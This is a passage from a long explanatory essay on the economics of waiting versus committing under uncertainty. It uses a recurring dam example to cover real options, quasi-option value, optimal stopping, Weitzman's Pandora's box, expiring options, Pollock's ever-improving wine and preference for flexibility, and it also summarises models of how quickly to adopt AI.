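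The result depends heavily on irreversibility. Suppose the +10 is a benefit of 1 every year for ever and the −8 is a harm of 0.8 every year, which add up to those totals at a discount factor of 0.9. If the council could remove the dam for free, it could build now and, if the dam proved harmful, remove it after a year at a loss of only 0.8. That plan is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 5.68, compared with 5.4 for waiting. Building now remains better as long as removal costs less than about 0.78. So the council has a reason to ask its engineers what removing a dam would cost before it asks what a survey would cost.

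### The widget factory

Dixit and Pindyck's book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) spread these ideas among economists. Its standard example is a factory that makes one widget a year forever, with no running costs. Siddiqui works through the calculation in *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets*. The factory costs $1,600, and the interest rate is 10 percent. A widget sells for $200 this year, and next year the price will either rise to $300 or fall to $100, with equal probability, and stay there.

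If the firm builds now, it can expect $200 this year and an average of $200 in every later year. The later years are worth 200/0.1 = $2,000 today, so the factory is worth $2,200 and the firm gains $600 after paying the $1,600 cost. If the firm waits and builds only after a rise in price, it has an even chance of receiving $300 a year from next year on, which is worth $3,000 today. The $1,600 paid next year is worth $1,455 today. Because the firm has only an even chance of building, its expected gain is half the difference, or $773, so waiting is better by $173. The firm should build at once only if the factory costs less than about $1,283, whereas under the ordinary rule it would build at any cost below $2,200.

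In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) uses a smaller version of this factory to consider whether the firm could insure itself instead of waiting. With the figures above, it could agree today to sell 11 widgets next year at $200 each. It would gain $1,100 on the contract if the price fell and lose $1,100 if the price rose. The factory would be worth $1,100 next year after a fall and $3,300 after a rise, so the factory and contract together would be worth $2,200 either way. But building now is still worth $600. The contract removes the firm's risk without raising its expected gain, while waiting raises the expected gain because the firm can avoid building an unprofitable factory if the price falls.

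The economist Ben Bernanke pointed out in 1983 that only the possible bad news matters when a firm chooses between building now and waiting. A firm that waits will still build if the price rises, so it gets the higher price from next year on either way. If the price may rise or fall by half, the firm should build at once when today's price is above $249. If the price may rise or fall by three quarters, the threshold is $388, and the whole increase is due to the larger fall.

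Uncertainty can make a project more attractive and still be a reason to postpone it. In another of Siddiqui's examples, the factory costs $2,000 and the price is certain to stay at $200. If the interest rate stays at 10 percent, building now is worth $200 and building next year $182, so the firm should build now. If the rate is instead equally likely to move to 5 or 15 percent, building now is worth $806, because a low rate raises the value of distant income by more than a high rate lowers it. But waiting a year is worth $1,000, so the firm should wait.

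A firm can also postpone part of a decision. Siddiqui describes a power company that needs 100 megawatts of capacity now and another 100 next year. Including running costs, one large coal plant would cost $579 million and two small oil plants would cost $611 million. But the cost of running an oil plant may soon rise or fall by half. If the company builds one oil plant now and chooses between oil and coal next year, its expected cost falls to $555 million. It gives up the savings from building one large plant, but it can respond to changes in the price of oil.

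### A threshold for values that keep changing

The widget firm's uncertainty ends after one year. If the price could move again in the second year, the price at which the firm should build at once would rise from $249 to $301. In a 1986 article, McDonald and Siegel studied the case in which the uncertainty never ends, and Dixit and Pindyck later made that model the centre of the theory.

In that model a firm can pay a cost I at any time to get a project whose value, V, drifts and fluctuates in percentage terms. The firm should wait until V reaches a threshold V*:

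V* = β/(β − 1) × I

β = ½ − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − ½)² + 2r/σ²]

Here σ is the project's volatility, meaning how much its value V typically moves in a year as a fraction of V, and r is the interest rate on a safe investment. What the firm loses each year by not owning the project, such as missed profits, is δ, also a fraction of V. When δ is above zero, β is greater than 1 and the threshold is higher than the cost.

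The multiple β/(β − 1) comes from two conditions. Below the threshold V*, the right to invest is worth A × V^β, where A is a constant. At the threshold, the firm must be indifferent between keeping the right and using it, so the right must be worth V* − I. The value of the right must also rise one-for-one with V there, or the firm could do better by moving the threshold. Dividing the first condition by the second gives V*/β = V* − I, so V* = β/(β − 1) × I.

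If r and δ are both 4 percent and volatility is 20 percent, β is 2 and the project must be worth twice its cost before the firm should invest. At 10 percent volatility the multiple is about 1.4, and at 40 percent it is about 3.7. A firm that loses more by waiting should invest at a lower multiple. At 20 percent volatility, raising δ from 4 to 8 percent lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.4.

These differ greatly from the textbook rule of investing as soon as V exceeds I. The differences may explain why, as Siddiqui remarks, firms in practice hold back until prices are well above their long-run average costs. But firms might also hold back because they are cautious or have trouble borrowing. A better test is whether firms invest less when they expect more volatility, and by how much.

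Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, tested the theory on oil drilling in Texas. Drilling suits the theory well because a firm can't recover the cost of a well once it has drilled it, but the oil will still be there next year if it waits. Economists can also use the prices of oil options to estimate how volatile traders expect the price of oil to be. Kellogg built a model of a firm deciding when to drill and compared its predictions with data on conventional wells drilled up to 2003. He found that firms changed their drilling in response to volatility by about as much as the theory predicts, and that a firm that ignored changes in volatility would lose an economically significant amount of money. The volatility implied by option prices explained the firms' behaviour better than measures based on past prices did. This result particularly supports the theory, because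 the value of waiting depends on future volatility.

*Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* reports a similar result for Canadian copper mines. It derives the price at which a mine should add capacity and compares that price with what the mines did. The theory accounted well for the size and timing of their investments.

Neither result shows that managers calculate option values. They may follow a rule of thumb, such as requiring higher returns in uncertain times, that leads to much the same decisions. Oil and copper firms can also watch a public price, and they make similar decisions repeatedly. A council that will only ever build one dam has neither advantage, so the evidence gives less reason to expect it to time its decision well.

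### When waiting also closes off options

The threshold formula assumes that the firm's opportunity lasts forever and that nobody else can take it. Pindyck mentions two common exceptions. A competitor may be about to enter a market with room for only one firm, or a patent or mining lease may be about to expire. The less time the firm has, and the more delay costs it, the less irreversibility should affect its decision.

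The council could face the same problem if somebody else wants the site. With full learning, it should still wait as long as the chance of losing the site within the year is below about 48 percent. If the wait would bring only the better geologist's opinion, that limit falls to about 25 percent, because the council would learn less by waiting.

Delay can also cause irreversible changes. Traeger counts both global warming and sunk investments among irreversible changes, and climate policy involves both. A country that cuts its emissions now puts money into power lines, railways and new factories that it can't get back if the climate proves less sensitive than it feared. Waiting adds carbon dioxide to the air, and much of it will stay there for centuries. The argument for keeping options open therefore applies to both courses, and which one it favours depends on the size of the two losses.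 Suppose that early spending of 1 would be wasted with probability 0.8, and that if it would not be wasted, postponing it would do extra damage of D. Waiting has the lower expected loss only if 0.2 × D is less than 0.8, which means D must be less than 4.

An irreversible change matters to this calculation only if somebody might later want to reverse it. A country can make up for a tonne emitted this year by emitting a tonne less in some later year. The fact that the tonne is permanent restricts the country's choices only if bad news could make it want to cut emissions by more than it then can, or if the extra carbon does damage in the meantime that no later cut would repair, such as the loss of an ice sheet. Building a railway ten years early wastes little money if the country would have built it anyway. So people on either side of the debate who only point out that something is permanent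 have not yet shown that it is a reason to wait or to act.

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result is also limited to projects that an agent carries out either in full or not at all, or whose benefits rise in proportion to their size. If an agent can choose how much to develop, and each extra unit is worth less than the one before, the prospect of learning can be a reason to develop more now.

Larry Epstein stated a condition in 1980 that settles many such cases. It concerns how the effect of a little more development today on the best result available later varies with what the agent will believe by then. If a graph of that effect against those beliefs bends downwards, the prospect of better information is a reason to develop less now, and if it bends upwards, a reason to develop more. If it bends both ways, the condition gives no answer.

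The council's dam meets the condition for developing less. Let p be the council's probability, a year from now, that the dam pays off. Leaving aside the cost of the delay itself, a council that has not yet built can then get 18p − 8 or 0, whichever is higher, while one that has built gets 18p − 8 even when that is negative. Having built therefore makes no difference when p is above 4/9, but the council loses more from it the further p falls below 4/9, so the graph bends downwards. If the council learns nothing during the year, p stays at 0.6 and it loses nothing by building early. If it learns everything, there is a 0.4 chance that p falls to 0, in which case it loses 8 by having built. The expected loss is 3.2, which discounted by a year gives the quasi-option value of 2.88.

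*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that Epstein's condition covers more cases than economists had thought. It also finds that the prospect of learning is not a reason to hold back in some cases where people are very unwilling to let their consumption vary over time. This is probably because people who expect to make better choices later are in effect richer, and those who want a steady standard of living will use up some of that wealth now. The effect does hold when information is worth more to an agent who has kept more options open. This was true of the dam, since a council that has already built it cannot use the survey.

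### When only use reveals the harm

So far the council has learned about the dam by letting time pass. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption for a whole economy deciding how quickly to adopt a powerful new technology, with generative AI as their main example. Each sector can keep the old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors that have already switched will be unable to switch back.

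A planner who wants the best result for society should let a sector switch to the new technology when the yearly gain is greater than the expected loss from being stuck with it. That expected loss is the chance of a disaster in the coming year, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the loss if it can't. Each year without a disaster makes the planner more confident that none is coming. The planner therefore starts with the sectors where the technology could do the least harm and adds the others as confidence grows, usually slowly at first and then faster.

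In one illustration, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster will ever happen. If one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back to the old one. The harm in each sector is between one and five times the sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's probability that one is coming falls from 20 to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

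When a disaster would do more harm than a technology does good, faster growth in the technology's abilities is a reason to adopt it more slowly. The harm grows with those abilities, so faster progress means a worse disaster. Faster growth also puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay now sacrifices relatively little. In sectors where the harm would be smaller than the benefit, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

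The figure of 40 years also depends partly on the illustration's assumption that the two technologies are equally good in the first year. At first, then, a sector gains almost nothing by switching. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first sector would switch only after about 18 years in the slower-growing case. If the new technology were already much better than the old one, the planner would have more reason to start early. Acemoglu and Lensman say that the values that determine the best path are hugely uncertain.

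They also find that unregulated firms will adopt the technology too early if they bear only part of the harm. One remedy they consider is to keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that society learns about a technology's harm just by waiting. He calls learning by waiting "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by use, where harm comes to light only if people use the technology. In his two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding this out in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it.

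Suppose that in each period full use of the technology brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If the probability of harm is 0.4, one period of use is worth 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a planner who can't learn anything should not adopt the technology. But a period of full use would reveal whether it is harmful. With probability 0.6 it would prove harmless, and the planner could keep using it in the second period, which adds 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If the planner can withdraw a harmful technology after the first period, full adoption is therefore worth −0.2 + 0.54 = 0.34, while waiting is worth 0.

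If the planner can't withdraw it, early use reveals the harm but also commits society to suffering it. At a probability of harm of 0.3, a planner who couldn't learn would adopt the technology everywhere at once, whereas one who can learn by use should start with about 59 percent of the economy. At 0.35, a planner who couldn't learn would refuse it altogether, whereas one who can learn by use should start with about 46 percent. (Some formulas in Gans's January 2024 draft contain slips, so these figures come directly from his payoffs.)

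| How society learns | If it can withdraw the technology | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt sooner | Adopt later if it looked worthwhile anyway; perhaps sooner if it did not |
| Without using it | No change | Adopt later if it looked worthwhile anyway; otherwise no change |

The table compares each case with one in which society learns nothing. Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for delay belongs in the bottom-right cell, and it is sound there. They defend their assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses of a technology before it is widely used. They also accept that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify trying the technology in a few sectors, though it might also increase the risk.

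The right assumption probably varies from one harm to another. Gans notes that testing before release works well for medicines and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial and still change how people behave once everyone is using it. But his model relies on the strong assumption that the chance of discovering harm rises in exact proportion to use. If a trial in one town would reveal nearly as much as adoption by a whole country, learning by use is a reason to run the trial, but gives little reason to speed up adoption everywhere else.

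The council may be in a similar position. If nobody can tell how the river will carry its silt until there is a dam across it, waiting a year is worth only 2.52 and the council should build now. But if a small, removable test dam on a side stream would settle the question within the year, the council should be willing to pay up to 2.6, in today's terms, to build it first.

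## Deciding how long to wait

So far the council has had only two dates to choose from, today and a year from now. In practice it could ask one geologist, then another, and stop whenever it had heard enough. The theory of optimal stopping deals with choices of this kind. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook, defines such a problem by a sequence of observations whose probabilities the agent knows, a reward for stopping after each one, and a reward for never stopping. The agent should continue as long as she expects a greater reward from continuing in the best possible way than from stopping now. This is hard to work out because the value of the next observation depends on what she would do after it, which depends in turn on the value of the observation after that.

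The textbook's standard example is a house sale. Suppose offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and waiting for each one costs the seller $2,000. If she turns an offer down, she is back where she started, so the value of continuing, V, never changes, and she should accept the first offer of at least V. The textbook's chapter *Applications* shows how to find V. The average amount by which the next offer exceeds V, counting lower offers as zero, must equal the cost of waiting for it, which makes V $80,000 here. On average she will see five offers, accept one worth $90,000 and spend $10,000 on waiting. It makes no difference whether earlier offers stay open, because V stays the same and any offer she rejected would still be too low.

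The seller needs to know roughly what offers to expect. Suppose she knows only how many will come, can rank those she has seen, and can't go back to one she has refused. If she wants the best chance of getting the highest offer, she should refuse about the first 37 percent and accept the next offer that is higher than all of those. Statisticians call this the secretary problem.

### Wald's two thresholds

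The council's geologists all give evidence about the same dam, so each answer changes what the council should expect from the next. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this kind of problem in the 1940s, with quality control of manufactured goods in mind. In his sequential probability ratio test, the tester compares two hypotheses and, after each observation, accepts one of them or takes another observation.

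To apply the test, the council converts its 0.6 probability that the dam will pay off into odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A geologist who is right 80 percent of the time is four times as likely to say yes if the dam will pay off as if it will do harm. Each yes therefore multiplies the odds by 4, and each no divides them by 4. The council sets an upper and a lower limit in advance. It builds the dam if the odds reach the upper limit, gives it up if they reach the lower one, and keeps asking while they are between the two.

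*Applications* derives the limits from the loss from each mistake and the fee for each observation. If the council stops when the probability is p, it faces an expected loss of 8(1 − p) by building or 10p by not building, and will choose whichever is smaller. That smaller loss is greatest at p = 4/9, the council's break-even probability, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1, so near either end a further opinion can't save enough to cover its fee. If stopping is best at some probability below 4/9, it is also best at every lower one, and if it is best at some probability above 4/9, it is also best at every higher one. The council should therefore keep seeking opinions only within a single range of probabilities, which widens as the fee falls.

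Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. Their result assumes exactly two hypotheses and observations that are independent once one knows which hypothesis is true. The independence assumption is the most likely to fail for the council. If all its geologists have read the same faulty drilling report, the tenth yes adds almost no evidence to the first, but the test would give both the same weight.

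### Looking more than one step ahead

Exact limits are often hard to calculate, so people use a shortcut. They compare stopping now with making one more observation and then stopping, and continue only if they expect the second option to be better. This one-step rule can end an inquiry too soon.

Suppose the first geologist has said yes, which raises the council's probability to 0.86. A single further opinion is worth nothing, because the council will build whatever the second geologist says. Even a no would only bring the probability back to 0.6. But the council could plan to ask a second geologist and, if she says no, a third. Both will say no with probability 0.126. The probability that the dam pays off would then be 0.27, and the council would save an expected 3.09 by not building. The plan is therefore worth 0.126 × 3.09, or about 0.39, before fees. The council will need the third opinion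 only 29 percent of the time, so it expects to pay for 1.29 opinions, and the plan is worthwhile if each costs less than about 0.30.

Even with this plan, the council can stop too soon. If two noes followed the yes, one more opinion would be worth about 1.02, because a yes would raise the probability back to 0.6. A council that can ask any number of geologists should keep asking after the first yes if each opinion costs less than about 0.41.

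The next table uses a fee of 0.2. Its last two columns show how much the council gains, after fees, compared with deciding at once.

| Yeses minus noes so far | Probability that the dam pays off | Gain from one more opinion | Gain from asking for as long as it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.96 | −0.20 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.86 | −0.20 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 2.17 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 1.76 |
| −2 | 0.09 | −0.20 | 0.24 |
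| −3 | 0.02 | −0.20 | 0 |

At this fee, the council should build once yeses outnumber noes by two and give up the dam once noes outnumber yeses by three. This plan takes 3.7 opinions on average and has an expected value of 4.97 after fees. If the council instead used the one-step rule after every answer, it would build once yeses led by one and give up once noes led by two, and the expected value would be 4.61. With only one opinion, it would be 3.96.

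The textbook's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains when the shortcut is reliable. If one more observation is worth its cost, continuing is right, because taking that observation and then stopping is better than stopping now. The rule can therefore err only by stopping too early. It never errs if the number of observations is limited and the problem is *monotone*, meaning that once the rule favours stopping, it would still do so whatever the agent observed next. The house sale is monotone if earlier offers stay open, because the best offer so far can never fall. The dam problem isn't monotone, because the rule favours stopping after one yes but would favour asking again if the next answer were no.

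Looking two steps ahead isn't always enough either. In one of the chapter's examples, a statistician wants to estimate how often a rare event occurs, and expects it about once in a hundred periods. If she considers only plans to observe for one or two periods, she has no reason to begin. But it is worth watching for one period if she plans to continue for forty more when the event occurs in that first period.

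### Choosing what to examine first

The council may also have to decide which of several possible sites to study first. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in 1979. In his version, an agent called Pandora faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize. She knows what each box costs to open and how likely each possible prize is. She can keep only one prize, and only from a box she has opened.

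For each box she works out a reservation value. This is the prize she would need to have in hand already to be indifferent about opening the box. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), the reservation value σ of a box with cost c and prize v is the solution of:

c = E[max(v − σ, 0)]

This is the house seller's condition again. Pandora then opens the boxes in descending order of reservation value and stops when the best prize she has found is larger than the reservation value of every box still closed. *Feasible Search Behavior* (2026) notes that if two boxes have the same reservation value, she can open either first.

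Suppose the council may build at only one of two sites, and the law requires a study of a site before building there.

| Site | Cost of the study | What the site may be worth | Expected worth | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 0.5 | 4 or 6, equally likely | 5 | 5 |
| Downstream | 1 | 12 with probability ¼, otherwise 0 | 3 | 8 |

The council should study the downstream site first, even though it has the lower expected worth, the more expensive study, the wider spread and the worse worst case. If that site turns out to be worth 12, the council can skip the upstream study and save its cost. Starting upstream would never save the cost of a study, because the downstream study would be worth paying for even if the upstream site turned out to be worth 6. Starting downstream is worth 5.375 and starting upstream 5.25, and the difference is the one-in-four chance of saving 0.5.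 *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* also describes a quick way to check such figures, which is to reduce every prize above its box's reservation value to that value and then take the average of the largest prize. Here that gives ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 4.5 = 5.375, and no way of searching can do better.

The rule is simple because, as *Pandora's Box Problem with Order Constraints* (2020) points out, each reservation value depends on one box alone. This no longer holds if the sites share the same rock, because a bad result at one then makes a bad result at the other more likely. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by recalculating the reservation values after each box. The rule also doesn't cover the council's original problem, in which the council could build without asking anyone. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) notes that Weitzman did not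 expect the rule to extend to more general problems.

Mistakes in the reservation values cause only limited losses. A box's mistaken value would be correct if the box had a different cost, and *Contextual Pandora's Box* (2022) proves that Pandora can't lose more than the total difference between those costs and the true ones. If the council took the downstream site's reservation value to be 3, which would be correct if the study cost 2.25 rather than 1, it could lose at most 1.25. It would actually lose 0.875, because it would study only the upstream site.

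### Options that expire at different times

Weitzman's boxes stay available for as long as Pandora searches, but many real options lapse. An agent who doesn't know when an option will lapse should settle for less than she would if it were sure to remain. Suppose waiting costs the house seller nothing, but there is a 10 percent chance before each new offer that the market will close and leave her with nothing. A formula in *Applications* implies that she should accept any offer above about $63,000. If the chance were 1 percent, she should hold out for about $87,000.

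Agents often know that some options will expire before others. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Commit and When to Defer*, model this situation as a "maturing Markov decision process". A Markov decision process is a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation the agent faces next. In a maturing one, the agent learns more at each stage but has fewer options left. Under their Expiring-Actions-First Principle, the agent should decide now about the options that are about to expire and postpone the other decisions, provided that the information gained by waiting at least makes up for the loss from the delay.

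To apply the test, one compares the value of three courses:

- acting now
- choosing an action now but carrying it out later
- waiting for the information and then choosing

For a council that would learn the truth about the dam within a year, these are worth 2.8, 2.52 and 5.4. The council loses 0.28 from delay alone but gains 2.88, the quasi-option value calculated earlier, from being able to choose after learning. It can therefore safely postpone the dam.

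Deciding on an offer before it expires can mean declining it. Suppose a quarry offers to sell the council the right to buy stone on terms that would save it 1 if it built the dam next year. The offer ends on Friday. The council will build with probability 0.6, so the right is worth 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 today. The council should buy the right if the price is 0.3 and let the offer lapse if the price is 0.6. In both cases it has to decide about the stone by Friday, but it can still wait to decide about the dam.

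If the agent would lose more by delaying than she would gain from the information, the test doesn't show that she should act now. She then has to compare each action she could postpone with the best of the expiring options, including moving on to the next stage. Liu and colleagues warn that delay can be harmful even when nobody charges a fee for it, since it may use up resources or close off later opportunities.

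The principle was tested in a simulated shop that orders stock on Mondays and Thursdays for delivery the following Monday. A regular supplier charges 1 per unit but takes no orders after Monday. A flexible supplier charges 1.5 per unit on either day. Weekly demand is 42, 84 or 126 units, with equal probability. The demand forecast is right about 58 percent of the time on Monday and 80 percent on Thursday. Postponing a flexible order costs nothing here, so the shop can leave all such orders until Thursday.

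Liu and colleagues trained programs by trial and error to run the shop. Some could order from either supplier on Monday, while others had to wait until Thursday to place flexible orders. Over ten training runs of each kind, the programs that had to wait earned an average of 2,514, compared with 2,381.5 for the others, a difference of 132.5 (95 percent confidence interval 57 to 213). In a version with daily orders, the difference was 214.6. The better forecast raised the earnings of the programs that waited by 354.5 and those of the others by 286.1. This comparison is weaker evidence because Liu and colleagues chose the 80 percent accuracy after trying several levels on the same test data, and the difference between the two gains was not clear at 75 or 85 percent.

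A perfect planner would earn no more with the restriction, since it could already wait whenever waiting was best. The restriction probably helped because programs with limited training had fewer poor choices to learn to avoid.

Liu and colleagues then added a surcharge to each flexible unit ordered on Thursday, and reduced the regular supplier's capacity so that flexible orders mattered more. For the final week of ordering, they calculated the best decisions exactly for 12 combinations of stock and forecast. Leaving every flexible order until Thursday lost nothing up to a surcharge of about 0.54 per unit, or 36 percent of the price. Above that, the shop did better to place some flexible orders early in at least some combinations, and at a surcharge of 1 this was true in six of the 12. In one of the six, the shop has 60 units in stock and a forecast of high demand. Ordering 60 regular and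 about 17 flexible units on Monday is worth 219.7 on average, whereas no plan that leaves all flexible orders until Thursday is worth more than 214.6.

The trained programs gained from always postponing flexible orders even at a much higher surcharge. Over whole test runs, programs that did so earned 52 more than unrestricted ones at a surcharge of 2, and fell clearly behind only at 3, by 91. These figures cover many weeks and the exact figures cover only the last, so the two are not directly comparable. But they suggest that a rule can lower a perfect planner's earnings and still raise those of a planner with limited training. In a separate comparison limited to the final week, programs that could order early wherever the model had not ruled it out did better than those that always postponed, at every surcharge tested from 1 upwards.

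### When every delay is an improvement

In all these problems, waiting eventually stops being worthwhile. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described a case in which it never does. Ordinary wine improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine "continues to get better forever" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Pollock asked when one should drink it. The puzzle requires an immortal owner, since death would set a deadline.

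Suppose the wine is worth n after n years. Each year the owner can gain 1 by waiting another year, but if she always waits, she never drinks it and gets nothing. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* mentions two problems of this type, in which the one-step rule always favours continuing and is "the worst of all stopping rules".

Looking further ahead doesn't help her, because whichever year she picks, the next is better. The theory guarantees that a best time to stop exists only under certain conditions. One is that never stopping is worth at least as much as the limit that the value of stopping approaches as she stops later and later. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* calls it "discontinuity at infinity" when an endless series of apparently sensible choices leads to something far worse than it seemed to be leading to. In *An Infinite Decision Puzzle*, Barrett and Arntzenius describe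 a similar case, in which an agent who takes the largest possible profit on each of infinitely many transactions ends up worse off than one who takes the smallest.

A deadline solves the owner's problem if somebody else sets it. If she has to drink the wine within 20 years, she should drink it in the twentieth. But if she sets the deadline herself, she faces the original problem again, since a later deadline is always better. If she chooses year 20, she would gain by moving the deadline to year 21 when year 20 arrives.

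A fixed plan has the same weaknesses, but any plan the owner keeps is better than never drinking the wine. The difficulty is keeping it. Ulysses needed ropes because he expected the sirens to distort his judgement. The owner also needs a way to bind herself, even though she judges the value of another year correctly. She might, for example, promise the wine to guests at a party in year 20, if breaking the promise would be worse for her than missing the improvement from an extra year. Philosophers have used puzzles like this to argue that even perfectly rational agents can benefit from being able to bind themselves.

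She could instead drink the wine once it is good enough. This works well if its quality has an upper limit. A wine worth 10n/(n + 1) after n years reaches 9 in year 9 and 9.9 in year 99 but never reaches 10, so she gives up less than 1 by drinking it in year 9. If the wine gains 1 every year without limit, it would eventually far exceed any level she sets. She can still decide to drink it at a certain level, but she needs some other reason for choosing that level, such as what the occasion calls for.

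In ordinary life, risk usually gives us a reason to stop waiting. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that the bottle will break, a wine worth n today has an expected value of 0.95(n + 1) next year. That is more than n only until year 19, when she should drink it. *Applications* uses the same reasoning for a burglar who must decide when to retire and will lose everything if he is caught. Discounting the future by 5 percent a year would have the same effect. But neither risk nor discounting gives her a reason to stop if the wine improves too quickly. If its value doubled every year, waiting another year would always have the higher expected value, but if she kept waiting, the bottle would almost certainly break before she drank from it.

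The council would be in the owner's position if geologists' opinions were free and delay did no harm. A longer inquiry could always bring the expected value of its decision closer to 6, but if it never stopped asking, it would never get a dam. Even a small fee limits how long it should keep asking. Since no amount of information about the dam is worth more than 3.2, a council that pays 0.2 for each opinion should never adopt a plan that it expects to require more than 16 opinions.

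## Keeping options open when future preferences are uncertain

So far, the council has known what it wanted but lacked facts about the dam. Now suppose its engineers have established that the dam will produce cheap power and ruin the river's fishery, but the council doesn't know how much it will care about either by next year. With probability 0.6 it will care more about power, and the dam will be worth +10 to it. With probability 0.4 it will care more about the river, and the dam will be worth −8. Leaving the valley alone is worth 0 in both cases.

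Building today is still worth 2.8, and waiting until the council knows what it wants is worth 6, ignoring the cost of the delay. The calculation is the same whether the council is uncertain about the ground or about its own future preferences. But a geological survey can't reveal what the council will want, so economists have asked what we can infer about the preferences an agent expects to have from the options she chooses to keep.

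### Choosing between menus

In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) model an agent who first picks a *menu*, which is a set of options, and later picks one option from it. Their example is a diner who must choose a menu now for a dinner several months away. A council that signs a contract to build a dam has picked a menu with only the dam on it. If it instead buys the right to build next year, its menu has two options, the dam and no dam.

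Somebody who knows exactly what she will want judges a menu by its best option, so for her a menu of two dishes is never better than both of the dishes alone. The council's menu of two is better than either option alone, even though the council now prefers the dam. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, took this pattern as the sign of an agent who is unsure of her future tastes. He assumed that she can rank all the menus consistently, and added two axioms:

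- A menu is at least as good as any smaller menu made from its options.
- If adding certain options to a menu makes it no better, adding them still makes it no better once the menu has gained other options as well.

The condition about added options makes sense for an agent who will choose only one option. If a diner gains nothing when soup is added to a menu with curry, she must expect to like curry at least as much as soup whatever her mood. She will then also gain nothing when soup is added to a menu with curry and pie.

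Kreps proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms ranks menus as if she had in mind a set S of possible future tastes. Each option b has some worth U(b, s) to her under each taste s, and the value of a menu x is

V(x) = Σₛ maxᵦ U(b, s)

where the maximum covers the options b on the menu. For each taste she takes the best option, and then she adds up the results.

| Menu | If the council comes to prefer power | If it comes to prefer the river | V |
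|---|---|---|---|
| Dam only | 6 | −3.2 | 2.8 |
| No dam only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 6 | 0 | 6 |

These numbers already include the probabilities, since 6 is 0.6 × 10 and −3.2 is 0.4 × −8. Even odds and payoffs of +12 and −6.4 would give the same table. Someone who sees only which menus the council picks therefore can't tell whether it thinks its preferences are likely to change or thinks a change is unlikely but important. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, show that data on what an agent later chooses from her menus can distinguish these cases, if she correctly foresees those choices.

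Gorno and Natenzon, in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, show that even without the condition about added options, uncertain tastes can explain the agent's ranking as long as larger menus are never worse. One can then always describe the agent as an extreme pessimist, who values a menu by the taste under which its best option is worth least. If the council applied that rule to the two tastes above, it would value keeping both options at 0, no more than giving up the dam.

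### Identifying the future tastes

Kreps's theorem guarantees that some set of tastes fits the agent's choices, but several different sets may fit. In an example from Dekel and colleagues, an agent choosing among menus made from three dishes prefers whichever menu has more dishes. Two sets of tastes explain her choices equally well. In the table, each column is a possible taste and each number is a dish's value under that taste.

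| Dish | First explanation | | | Second explanation | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Soup | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Pie | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 under the first explanation, and 3, 5 and 6 under the second. Longer menus are worth more under both, even though the two explanations have no taste in common.

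Dekel and colleagues solved the problem by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose the diner's menu offers curry or a coin toss between soup and pie, and a coin toss between curry and soup is then added. The addition leaves the menu's value at 5 on the first explanation but raises it from 4.5 to 5 on the second. They proved that the set of tastes is essentially unique if each taste ranks lotteries by expected utility. The size of the set therefore measures how uncertain an agent is about what she will want.

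They also dropped the assumption that a larger menu is never worse. An agent may foresee a mood in which she will want something she would now rather not have. Unlike in Kreps's framework, her choices of menu reveal which moods she wants to provide for and which she wants to guard against, because the set of tastes is unique.

Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in people who cannot list everything that might happen. The council can't name every event that might change its mind about the river, but it may still act as if it had a list of the attitudes it might end up with. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether such an agent truly foresees those attitudes or only behaves as if it does.

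### "Whenever in doubt, don't commit"

The council may also be unsure how to rank the menus themselves, such as whether a contract for the dam is better or worse than the right to decide next year. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study an agent who handles such doubts with a rule: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." They describe her with two rankings. One contains her settled judgements and may be incomplete. The other is complete and describes what she chooses, with the rule settling whatever her judgements leave undecided.

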